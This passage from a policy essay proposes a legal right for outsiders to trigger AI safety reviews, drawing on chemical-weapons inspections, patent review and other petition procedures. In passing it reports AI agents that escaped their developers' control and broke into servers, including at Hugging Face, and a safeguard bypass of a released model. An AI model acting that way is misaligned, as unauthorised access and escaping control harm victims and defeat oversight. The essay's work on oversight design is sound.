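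The voting rule can't explain why nearly three decades have passed without a request, since even an unpopular one would probably survive the vote. The practical problems aren't a convincing explanation either, because the OPCW has sent teams on other difficult missions, including to Syria. Four main explanations remain, and all of them could be partly true.

One possible reason is the political risk of requesting an inspection. Accusing another country doesn't seem too risky by itself, because governments do so openly. Britain's November statement, for example, called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. But if an inspection team found nothing in 84 hours, the accused government could cite the report as proof of its innocence, even if it had moved the evidence. The accuser might also have to reveal what its spies knew. These are plausible reasons for caution, but governments seldom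 publish why they didn't make a request, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Fear of retaliation is harder still to test. A state that demanded access to a rival's military base could expect the rival to demand the same in return, and managed access would only partly limit what inspectors could learn. This might explain why major military powers do not request inspections, but it is less convincing for small states with few secrets. Russia accuses Ukraine of breaking the convention, but Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Council that Russia was avoiding the treaty's verification mechanisms because it had no credible evidence. Another possible explanation is that Russia fears inspections of its own sites.

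The evidence that states use other channels is much better. The OPCW lists missions concerning the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. After the Skripal poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples in England, and they confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used. Britain didn't need Russia's permission, and the Council didn't vote on the visit. But experts on such a visit can't establish where the poison was made, because they don't enter the suspected state.

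States can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another government, which must reply within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, they can ask for further explanation and eventually for a special session. France and other states jointly made such a request on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). This is a gentler way to raise a suspicion, but it depends on the suspected government answering honestly.

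Sometimes another channel suits the problem better. Ukraine says Russian troops use riot control agents such as tear gas on the battlefield. The convention forbids this but lets police use the same chemicals, so finding them in a Russian warehouse would prove little. Ukraine instead asked the OPCW for an independent mechanism to collect evidence and identify those responsible, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

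The choice of channel in Sudan is harder to defend on those grounds. Britain has repeatedly asked Sudan's government to investigate the allegations itself. A challenge inspection would be more independent, though the country is at war and inspectors would need a specific site to visit.

### Deterrence and the Syrian case

Syria is a strong counterexample to the most favourable explanation, which is that the threat of inspection works so well that nobody needs to carry it out. Some successes may still be invisible, because a government that considered building a secret weapons plant and decided against it would leave little evidence.

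Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria had declared. The peace research institute SIPRI notes that OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, and that member states tried for a decade to bring Syria into compliance, without success. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat had also concluded that Syria's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. During that decade, any other member could have demanded an inspection of a suspected site. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have blocked it without the votes of at least 30 other members.

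The scale of the deception became clearer after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, beyond the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that dozens of munitions hidden by Assad's government had been found. The new government added munitions and storage sites to the country's declaration on 15 June, SNHR reports, and Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August.

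Challenge inspections might not have found those weapons sooner. A state requesting one must say where it wants inspectors to go, and it may suspect that a country has hidden munitions without knowing which building they are in. The OPCW already had teams working on Syria, which may have made a confrontation seem unnecessary. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still considered the option after a chlorine attack in the town of Douma killed about 43 people in 2018, but no government tried it.

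The threat of inspection did not deter at least one determined government, Syria's. The threat may also have weakened over time, since a government planning to cheat can see that nobody has used the procedure, even against Assad. The best-documented explanation for why nobody requested an inspection is that governments used other channels. That doesn't fully explain why they kept choosing channels that left the suspected state with more control. They probably did so partly because they feared a failed inspection.

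### Only governments may ask

Only states can demand an inspection. The OPCW (2025) stresses that its Secretariat can't start any investigation itself, however credible an allegation is. Unlike the CAO's head, who can open a case without a complaint, the OPCW's Director-General can't do so even if her own inspectors find serious gaps in a country's declaration.

Private individuals cannot request an inspection either. A Syrian soldier who knew where Assad's munitions were would have had to reach a foreign government, convince it he was telling the truth, and hope it would risk being wrong in front of 192 other governments.

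## Designing a right for outsiders to open AI safety reviews

A right to open AI safety reviews could include features of any of the procedures described above. The table compares them, along with the American procedure for challenging patents, for which there are unusually good statistics on what happens when a gatekeeper changes its policy.

| Case | Who may ask | Threshold test | Who decides | Deadline | Effect of silence | Appeal | Record of use |
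|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' frameworks | No outsider | Developer's own | Developer | None | None | None | No formal route to use |
| EU expert alerts | 31 of 60 panel members | "Reason to suspect" an EU-level or systemic risk | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | None | Narrow EU court action | No alert on the public record |
| California incident reports | Anyone | A "critical safety incident" | Emergency office | None | None | None | Reports are confidential |
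| Nuclear plants | Anyone | Facts supporting a named action | NRC staff | "Reasonable time" | None | Almost none | NRC granted 95 of 412 at least in part |
| Car defects | Any interested person | Reasonable possibility of an order | NHTSA | 120 days | None | Almost none | A handful of petitions a year |
| Toxic chemicals | Anyone | Facts showing a need for action | EPA, then a judge | 90 days | Counts as a refusal | Federal trial court | EPA granted 4 of 34 at least in part |
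| Food ingredients | Anyone | Genuine dispute among experts | FDA | 180 days, but a holding reply is enough | None | Suit over delay | FDA had decided 1 of 11 petitions from 2004–2008 |
| Canadian projects | Anyone | Possible harm within federal jurisdiction | Environment minister | 90 days, with pauses | None | Judicial review | At least 4 successes from dozens of requests |
| UK consumer super-complaints | Groups that ministers designate | Market "appears to be" significantly harming consumers | Regulator | 90 days | None | Tribunal, for some decisions | About 12 of 13 led to some action |
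| UK online safety | Groups that Ofcom finds eligible | Material risk of significant harm | Ofcom | 120 days | None | None in the regulations | None by July 2026 |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two affected people | Assertion of harm and serious breach | Board, on technical points | 42 business days, then no limit for the Board | None | None | Panel investigated 34 of 89 requests |
| World Bank Group's CAO | One affected person | Preliminary signs of harm and breach | Head of the CAO | 150 business days, plus extensions | Investigation survives management's objection | None | Board suspended microfinance cases in 2026 |
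| Chemical weapons | Any member state | Complete, and not frivolous or abusive | 31 of 41 Council members can stop it | 12 hours | Inspection goes ahead | Review of abuse afterwards | Never used |
| US patents | Anyone but the owner | Reasonable likelihood of success | Patent office | About six months | None | None | 68% of decided petitions succeeded in 2024, 38% in 2026 |

In 11 of the 14 rows, silence has no automatic effect. The exceptions are toxic chemicals, where the petitioner can sue, and the CAO and chemical weapons, where the inquiry goes ahead. None of the AI procedures gives an ordinary outsider an answer by a fixed date.

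The procedures differ most in how they limit access. Anyone may petition the NRC about a nuclear plant, but it usually rejects the petition. British super-complaints, which only a few groups can make, usually lead to some action. The chemical weapons treaty has the strongest trigger in the table, but only governments can use it, and none ever has. Success rates are not a fair way to rank the procedures, because some requesters choose their cases far more carefully than others.

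### Who may ask

Letting anyone request a review makes sense because nobody can predict who will notice a danger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the term "epistemic standing" for the question of whose knowledge counts in a decision to stop an AI system. The pharmacists who saw eleven dosing errors know something the developer and regulator don't, and a company with strange entries in its server logs might too.

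Even if anyone can file a complaint, the complaints won't be a fair sample of problems. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in other fields, cites research in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods complained less about street conditions. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would hear most from people with the time and confidence to complain.

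Limiting the right to affected people would keep out campaigners who simply dislike AI, but it would also keep out a biologist who finds that a model could help someone make a weapon. Designated groups file better complaints, but there may be no group yet for a new danger. Experts understand the models, but requiring 31 of them to agree is slow.

A sensible compromise would let anyone harmed by an AI system file a request alone, and require everyone else to get a signature from one independent specialist or an established organisation. The biologist could sign her own request as a specialist. Some cranks would also find a signatory, but the threshold test could screen out their requests.

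Outsiders who qualify to open a review need a right they can invoke. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish such a right from a duty that binds only an agency. North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking, for any AI rule, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the harm.

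Published proposals often give outsiders no right to open a review. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let whistleblowers and developers' own incident reports prompt a "for-cause" examination, but it gives nobody else a way to petition for one. Raji and colleagues come closer. They propose a national system in which third parties could file complaints about algorithms and regulators would use the complaints to choose audit targets, though regulators wouldn't have to answer any particular complaint.

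### What may be challenged

A breach of the developer's own framework is the easiest ground for review to assess, because the text is public. It is also the narrowest, because the developer wrote the text and can rewrite it, and because OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project depended on what the wording of its own framework meant.

Using an incident as the trigger gives the reviewer facts to work with, but it means waiting for harm. Drafters also struggle to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. A short list of examples in the statute, such as an AI agent entering somebody else's computers without permission, would save years of argument.

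Reviewing a model before release can prevent harm altogether. But outsiders seldom know that an unreleased model exists, and a rival could use a request to seek secrets or disrupt a launch. The right could cover an unreleased model if the developer has announced that it may have crossed a danger threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, or if the model has already acted outside the company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

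Outsiders could be given a right to challenge either a model or the company that made it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should apply to large developers because tests based on a model's properties go out of date. Its example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a vetoed California bill. The paper isn't about petitions, but its argument also applies to them, because a company can't end a request about how it tests its agents by retiring one model. The drawback is that a right limited to large developers may miss a small firm with a dangerous model, so it should probably cover any developer after an actual incident.

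### Evidence from people who can't see the model

A test that demands proof from people without the logs would reject nearly everyone, including those who are right. But developers can fairly object that making an accusation takes much less effort than answering one. A published review can also damage a company that has done nothing wrong.

Outsiders' complaints contain useful information. Raji and colleagues cite one analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections, and another in which reports of reactions to new vaccines predicted real safety problems. They add that third-party reporting works best when the third parties have good information. So the test should require only what the requester can know. The pharmacists should supply the prompts, the answers and the correct doses, and the regulator should get the model's records from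 the developer.

An invented example shows roughly how much different thresholds would cost. Suppose an AI safety office receives 400 requests a year, far more than the NRC and EPA get combined, and a full review would confirm a serious danger in 20 of them. Under a loose threshold ("reason to suspect"), 90% of those 20 requests pass, as do 40% of the other 380. Under a strict threshold ("probably dangerous"), 40% of the 20 pass, as do 5% of the rest. Reading a request takes three working days, and a full review takes 60. Each examiner works 220 days a year and costs $300,000 a year.

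The last column adds a short examination after the loose test. For each request that passes the test, an examiner spends five days reviewing the developer's records. The examiner forwards 17 of the 18 sound requests and one in eight of the others.

| | Loose | Strict | Loose, then a short look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that pass the threshold | 170 | 27 | 170 |
| Full reviews | 170 | 27 | 36 |
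| Serious dangers missed, out of 20 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Examiners needed | 52 | 13 | 19 |
| Yearly cost | $15.5 million | $3.8 million | $5.7 million |

The strict threshold costs little but misses most of the dangers. The loose threshold would cost more than the entire budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives that budget as $15 million. The short look catches nearly as much as the loose threshold for a little over a third of the cost.

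That result depends heavily on the short look being accurate. If the office recognised only 12 of the 18 sound requests, it would miss eight dangers instead of three. The result also depends on the examiner getting the records within days. NHTSA did something similar with the Tesla petition, but it took more than 15 months.

A flood of requests would overwhelm all three designs. With 4,000 requests and the same 20 dangers, just reading the requests would take 55 people. The office would have to merge duplicates, so that thousands of copies of the same letter count as one request. NHTSA gets only a handful of petitions each year, which suggests that such floods are unlikely, though chatbots have made petitions much easier to write.

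### Who decides

Reviewers should question developers, who know their models best, but developers should not decide whether a review opens, because they have the most to lose from one. Private auditors might be quicker than a government agency, but Sexton warns that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps. Sexton also warns that giving the executive branch the power to open reviews invites interference from the White House.

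He gives a recent example. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The company was Amazon, according to the headline of a Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and so withdrew the model from everyone.

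An outsider triggered action within three days, faster than any procedure in the table except the one for chemical weapons. This worked because the outsider could reach officials by telephone, which the pharmacists couldn't have done. Anthropic, which thought the flaw was narrow and already known, had no procedure for contesting the decision before it took effect.

A statute could let a regulator decide whether to open a review and still leave it almost complete freedom in that decision. American patent law provides quantitative evidence of what can result.

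### How one official nearly closed a working procedure

Since 2012, a procedure called inter partes review has let anyone except a patent's owner ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to reconsider whether the patent is valid. The petitioner must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one of the patent's claims. For more than a decade, panels of administrative judges decided whether to open each review. In the year to September 2024, they opened 68% of the reviews they ruled on, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). That figure includes a small number of similar challenges to newer patents.

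In March 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, announced that she would consider refusing petitions, whatever their merits, so that the judges could keep up with other work. From 20 October her successor, John Squires, decided personally whether any review would open (Carrano, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges*).

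He refused the first 34 petitions without giving reasons (Crouch, 2025, *An Era of No*). By 1 December he had decided 105 petitions and granted four. *So You're Telling Me There's a Chance* (Crouch, 2025) counts 99 refusals on discretionary grounds and two on the merits.

The rate recovered somewhat, but from October 2025 to June 2026 only 38% of decided petitions led to a review. The director refused 407 at his discretion. Of the 416 decided on the merits or other grounds, 314 (75%) succeeded. If the 407 had succeeded at the same rate, about 300 more reviews would have opened. The number would probably have been lower, since the petitions he let through were presumably stronger.

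Many petitioners stopped asking for inter partes review. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025) record 1,361 petitions in the year to September 2025, or about 113 a month. Over the next nine months, the average fell to 39 a month. Other changes may have contributed, but few companies will prepare an expensive petition that the director is likely to refuse without reading the argument. Petitioners also couldn't rely on an early success. Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, found 24 cases that Squires first let through the discretionary stage and later decided he should have refused.

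The courts didn't help, because the statute makes these decisions "final and nonappealable". The federal appeals court for patents turned down every company that asked it to order the office to change course, according to Fish & Richardson's *Federal Circuit Denies All Mandamus Petitions Challenging Discretionary Denial Policies*. The court told Motorola that it could still challenge the policy in a separate suit in a trial court, according to Morrison Foerster's *Mandamus Muddle*, but Motorola argued that winning wouldn't revive its own petition.

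The office had a real reason to ration reviews, because the same judges hear appeals from inventors whose applications it has rejected. An official reported a "striking reduction" in how long those appeals had been pending, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). An AI regulator could make the same argument about its examiners, and might be right. But workload doesn't explain why the office gave no reasons for its first refusals.

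The procedure has since partly reopened. Davis (2026) reports in *Squires Grants 10 Patent Review Bids, Rejects 2 Others* that Squires granted ten petitions and refused two in one batch in October 2026. Quinn (2026) reports in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* that the judges again decide whether petitions have merit from 16 November. Most refusals had been discretionary, so this change may not restore the old rate of granted petitions.

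Squires needed no new statute to take over these decisions or to hand them back. A future head of an AI safety office who thought reviews were holding the industry back could do much the same. To prevent that, the statute would have to list the permitted grounds for refusal, require the office to give reasons, and let an outside body check them. That body could be small, because it would check only whether the office had used a permitted ground honestly, which is far easier than judging whether a model is safe.

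### Silence, and the speed of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time between changes in the capability lead was about seven weeks. A 90-day limit for replying to a complaint is nearly 13 weeks, and Ofcom's 120-day limit is about 17, so the model that leads when a complaint is filed may no longer lead when the reply comes. Fable 5 was released, suspended and then restored worldwide on 1 July, 22 days after its release. A regulator with 90 days to answer a complaint filed on release day would have had until 7 September.

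A 90-day wait for an answer is less of a problem for some dangers. A model usually stays on sale after a more capable one is released, and hospitals may use a product built on it for years, so the pharmacists could accept the wait. But 90 days is too long when the danger comes from a model being the most capable yet.

If deadlines are very short, a busy office will meet them by refusing requests. It would be better to set a short deadline for deciding whether to open a review and a longer one for deciding what the evidence means. A request could also carry over to the next model unless the developer shows that the new model doesn't have the problem.

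What happens when the office misses its deadline to answer a request matters more than how long the deadline is. If silence counts as a denial, the requester has to go to court, where the fluoride petitioners spent more than seven years getting a judgment. If the review starts automatically instead, a bad request wastes some examiners' time.

Some proposals instead allow release by default. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a framework under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may release it if CAISI doesn't finish on time. "The gate therefore binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity," it concludes. If the evaluator were underfunded, developers could release models it hadn't finished testing.

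ARI's blueprint would also favour the developer if the government doesn't act in time, but in a different situation. An emergency order halting a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That is reasonable, because the order stops a company's business before anyone has tested the evidence. A review that only examines records imposes much less, so it needs less protection against being opened by mistake.

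### Should filing pause anything?

A review is useless if it finishes after a model has helped someone attack a power grid. ARI's blueprint would therefore halt further development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. That might work when the dispute is between a developer and a government examiner, but if any outsider could raise one, every petitioner could halt a developer's work.

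Perez discusses the stop button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, which makes sense when the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. People can still fail to press it, or press it without cause and injure riders. Stopping an AI model that hospitals and banks depend on could do more damage, and the person requesting the stop may not know who depends on it.

A legal pause might not work. Perez had two language models classify reports of about 1,400 AI incidents and found no record of the system being stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. For systems that act on their own, the technical means to stop them was mostly lacking, rather than the legal authority. Classifications by language models deserve some caution, but a regulator can't pause an agent that its developer has lost track of.

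Filing should therefore automatically pause only the deletion of records. Keeping logs for a few weeks is a small burden for a developer, and without them nobody can reconstruct what happened. Any restriction on the model itself should require a separate decision by the regulator, evidence of imminent harm, and a quick way to appeal to a judge.

### Secrets and money

Developers will say that outsiders could use a review to learn how their models work, or how to attack them. ARI would address this by keeping filings confidential and publishing summaries only of information about safety, testing and oversight. For a complaint about a particular incident, a better model is the chemical weapons treaty's managed access, which lets a party withhold something but requires it to address the suspicion in another way. A developer could keep its training methods from the requester but would have to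 show an examiner enough to establish whether its agent entered the requester's servers.

The requester should get the answer to that question even if the rest stays secret. A company that learns only that the office has "closed the matter" can't tell whether its systems are safe.

Warning the developer too early also risks giving it time to alter or delete records. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. The order to preserve records should therefore reach the developer no later than news of the complaint.

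The evidence on how to pay auditors is unusually clear. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they audited. ARI would likewise route developers' fees for private examiners through a fund run by the regulator. It would also cap the share of income an examiner could earn from any one developer, and require rotation.

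Developers could object that they would be paying for unfounded complaints. Charging requesters would answer this objection and discourage weak requests, but it would also discourage the pharmacists. It seems fairer to fund reviews through a levy on large developers and make anyone who knowingly files false evidence pay costs. The fund would need more money than today's budgets provide. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, mostly for work unrelated to outside requests.

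### Rivals, delay and bigger dangers

Competitors will use any such right. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells its own models, so its motives for reporting Fable 5 are hard to guess. But a rival may be one of the few organisations able to find a flaw in an advanced model, and the Tesla petition showed that a financial motive does little harm if the regulator checks the data itself. Requesters should have to declare their financial interests, and the office should judge the evidence.

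A rule that filing never postpones a release by itself would remove most of the incentive to file just to cause delay. Congress took a similar approach with medicines after brand-name manufacturers had been raising safety concerns about generic rivals in petitions to the FDA. In 2007 it barred the agency from holding up a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it. Developers could also cause delay by answering questions slowly, so the clock should keep running while the office waits for their answers.

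The most serious objection is that requests would pull examiners away from greater risks. An office might be investigating a model that could help make a pathogen when 30 complaints about rude chatbots arrive. Raji and colleagues mention a system of restaurant notices that led inspectors to spend their time arguing about the notices' accuracy instead of looking for hazards.

The office could reserve a fixed share of its examiners' time for outside requests, perhaps a fifth, so that the requests neither take up all their time nor get ignored. It could also postpone a full review by naming the more urgent work it was doing, roughly as EPA can under the chemicals law. But the office may not know which risks are greatest. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach of the Medicare portal when it happened, and a complaint that looks minor may be the first sign of something worse.

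### A worked procedure

The following procedure is an illustration, not a published proposal. A company that stores medical scans finds that something has broken into its servers and copied patients' files. The speed and pattern of the attack suggest an AI agent, but the company doesn't know whose. Hugging Face was in the same position in July 2026. The company turns to a national AI Safety Office.

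| Day | What happens | If the responsible party does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files its server logs and describes the damage. It needn't name a developer. All large developers must now keep their agents' records for the dates in question. | The duty to keep records applies anyway |
| 2 | The Office sends the technical traces of the attack to those developers. | The company may send them itself |
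| 5 | Each developer states whether the agent was its own, over the signature of a named executive. One says yes. | The Office may inspect a silent developer's records |
| 7 | The Office accepts the request or refuses it with reasons from a list in the statute. | A short look starts on day 8 |
| 8–14 | One examiner reads the developer's records of the agent and warns any other victims they reveal. | The company may ask the appeal panel to appoint an examiner |
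| 21 | After hearing both sides, the Office opens a full review, closes the case with reasons, or postpones it and names the more urgent work. | A full review starts on day 22 |
| 22–49 | Three examiners establish how the agent escaped, what the developer knew, and whether it could happen again. | The developer pays a daily fine for withholding records |
| 49 | The Office publishes its findings without the secrets and gives the company a full account of its own breach. | The appeal panel can order publication |

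If the Office refuses or postpones the case, the company has a week to appeal to a panel of three people from outside the Office. If the panel doesn't rule within ten days, the next stage begins.

Day 49 is seven weeks after filing, so the findings would often arrive before the leading model had changed more than once. Four weeks for the full review is tight but plausible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on the Hugging Face attack 44 days after it ended, though OpenAI was cooperating and METR called its investigation brief.

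The developer can keep selling its models during the review unless the Office separately finds a danger of imminent harm. If the examiner finds on day 10 that the agent is still uncontained, the Office could ask for an emergency order the same day.

The procedure is weakest on day 5. If the attacker were a person, or someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computers, every developer would truthfully answer no, and the Office would pass the logs to the police and close the case. But a developer that had lost track of its agent might mistakenly answer no, so the Office would need to check some answers against the records developers have had to keep since day 0.
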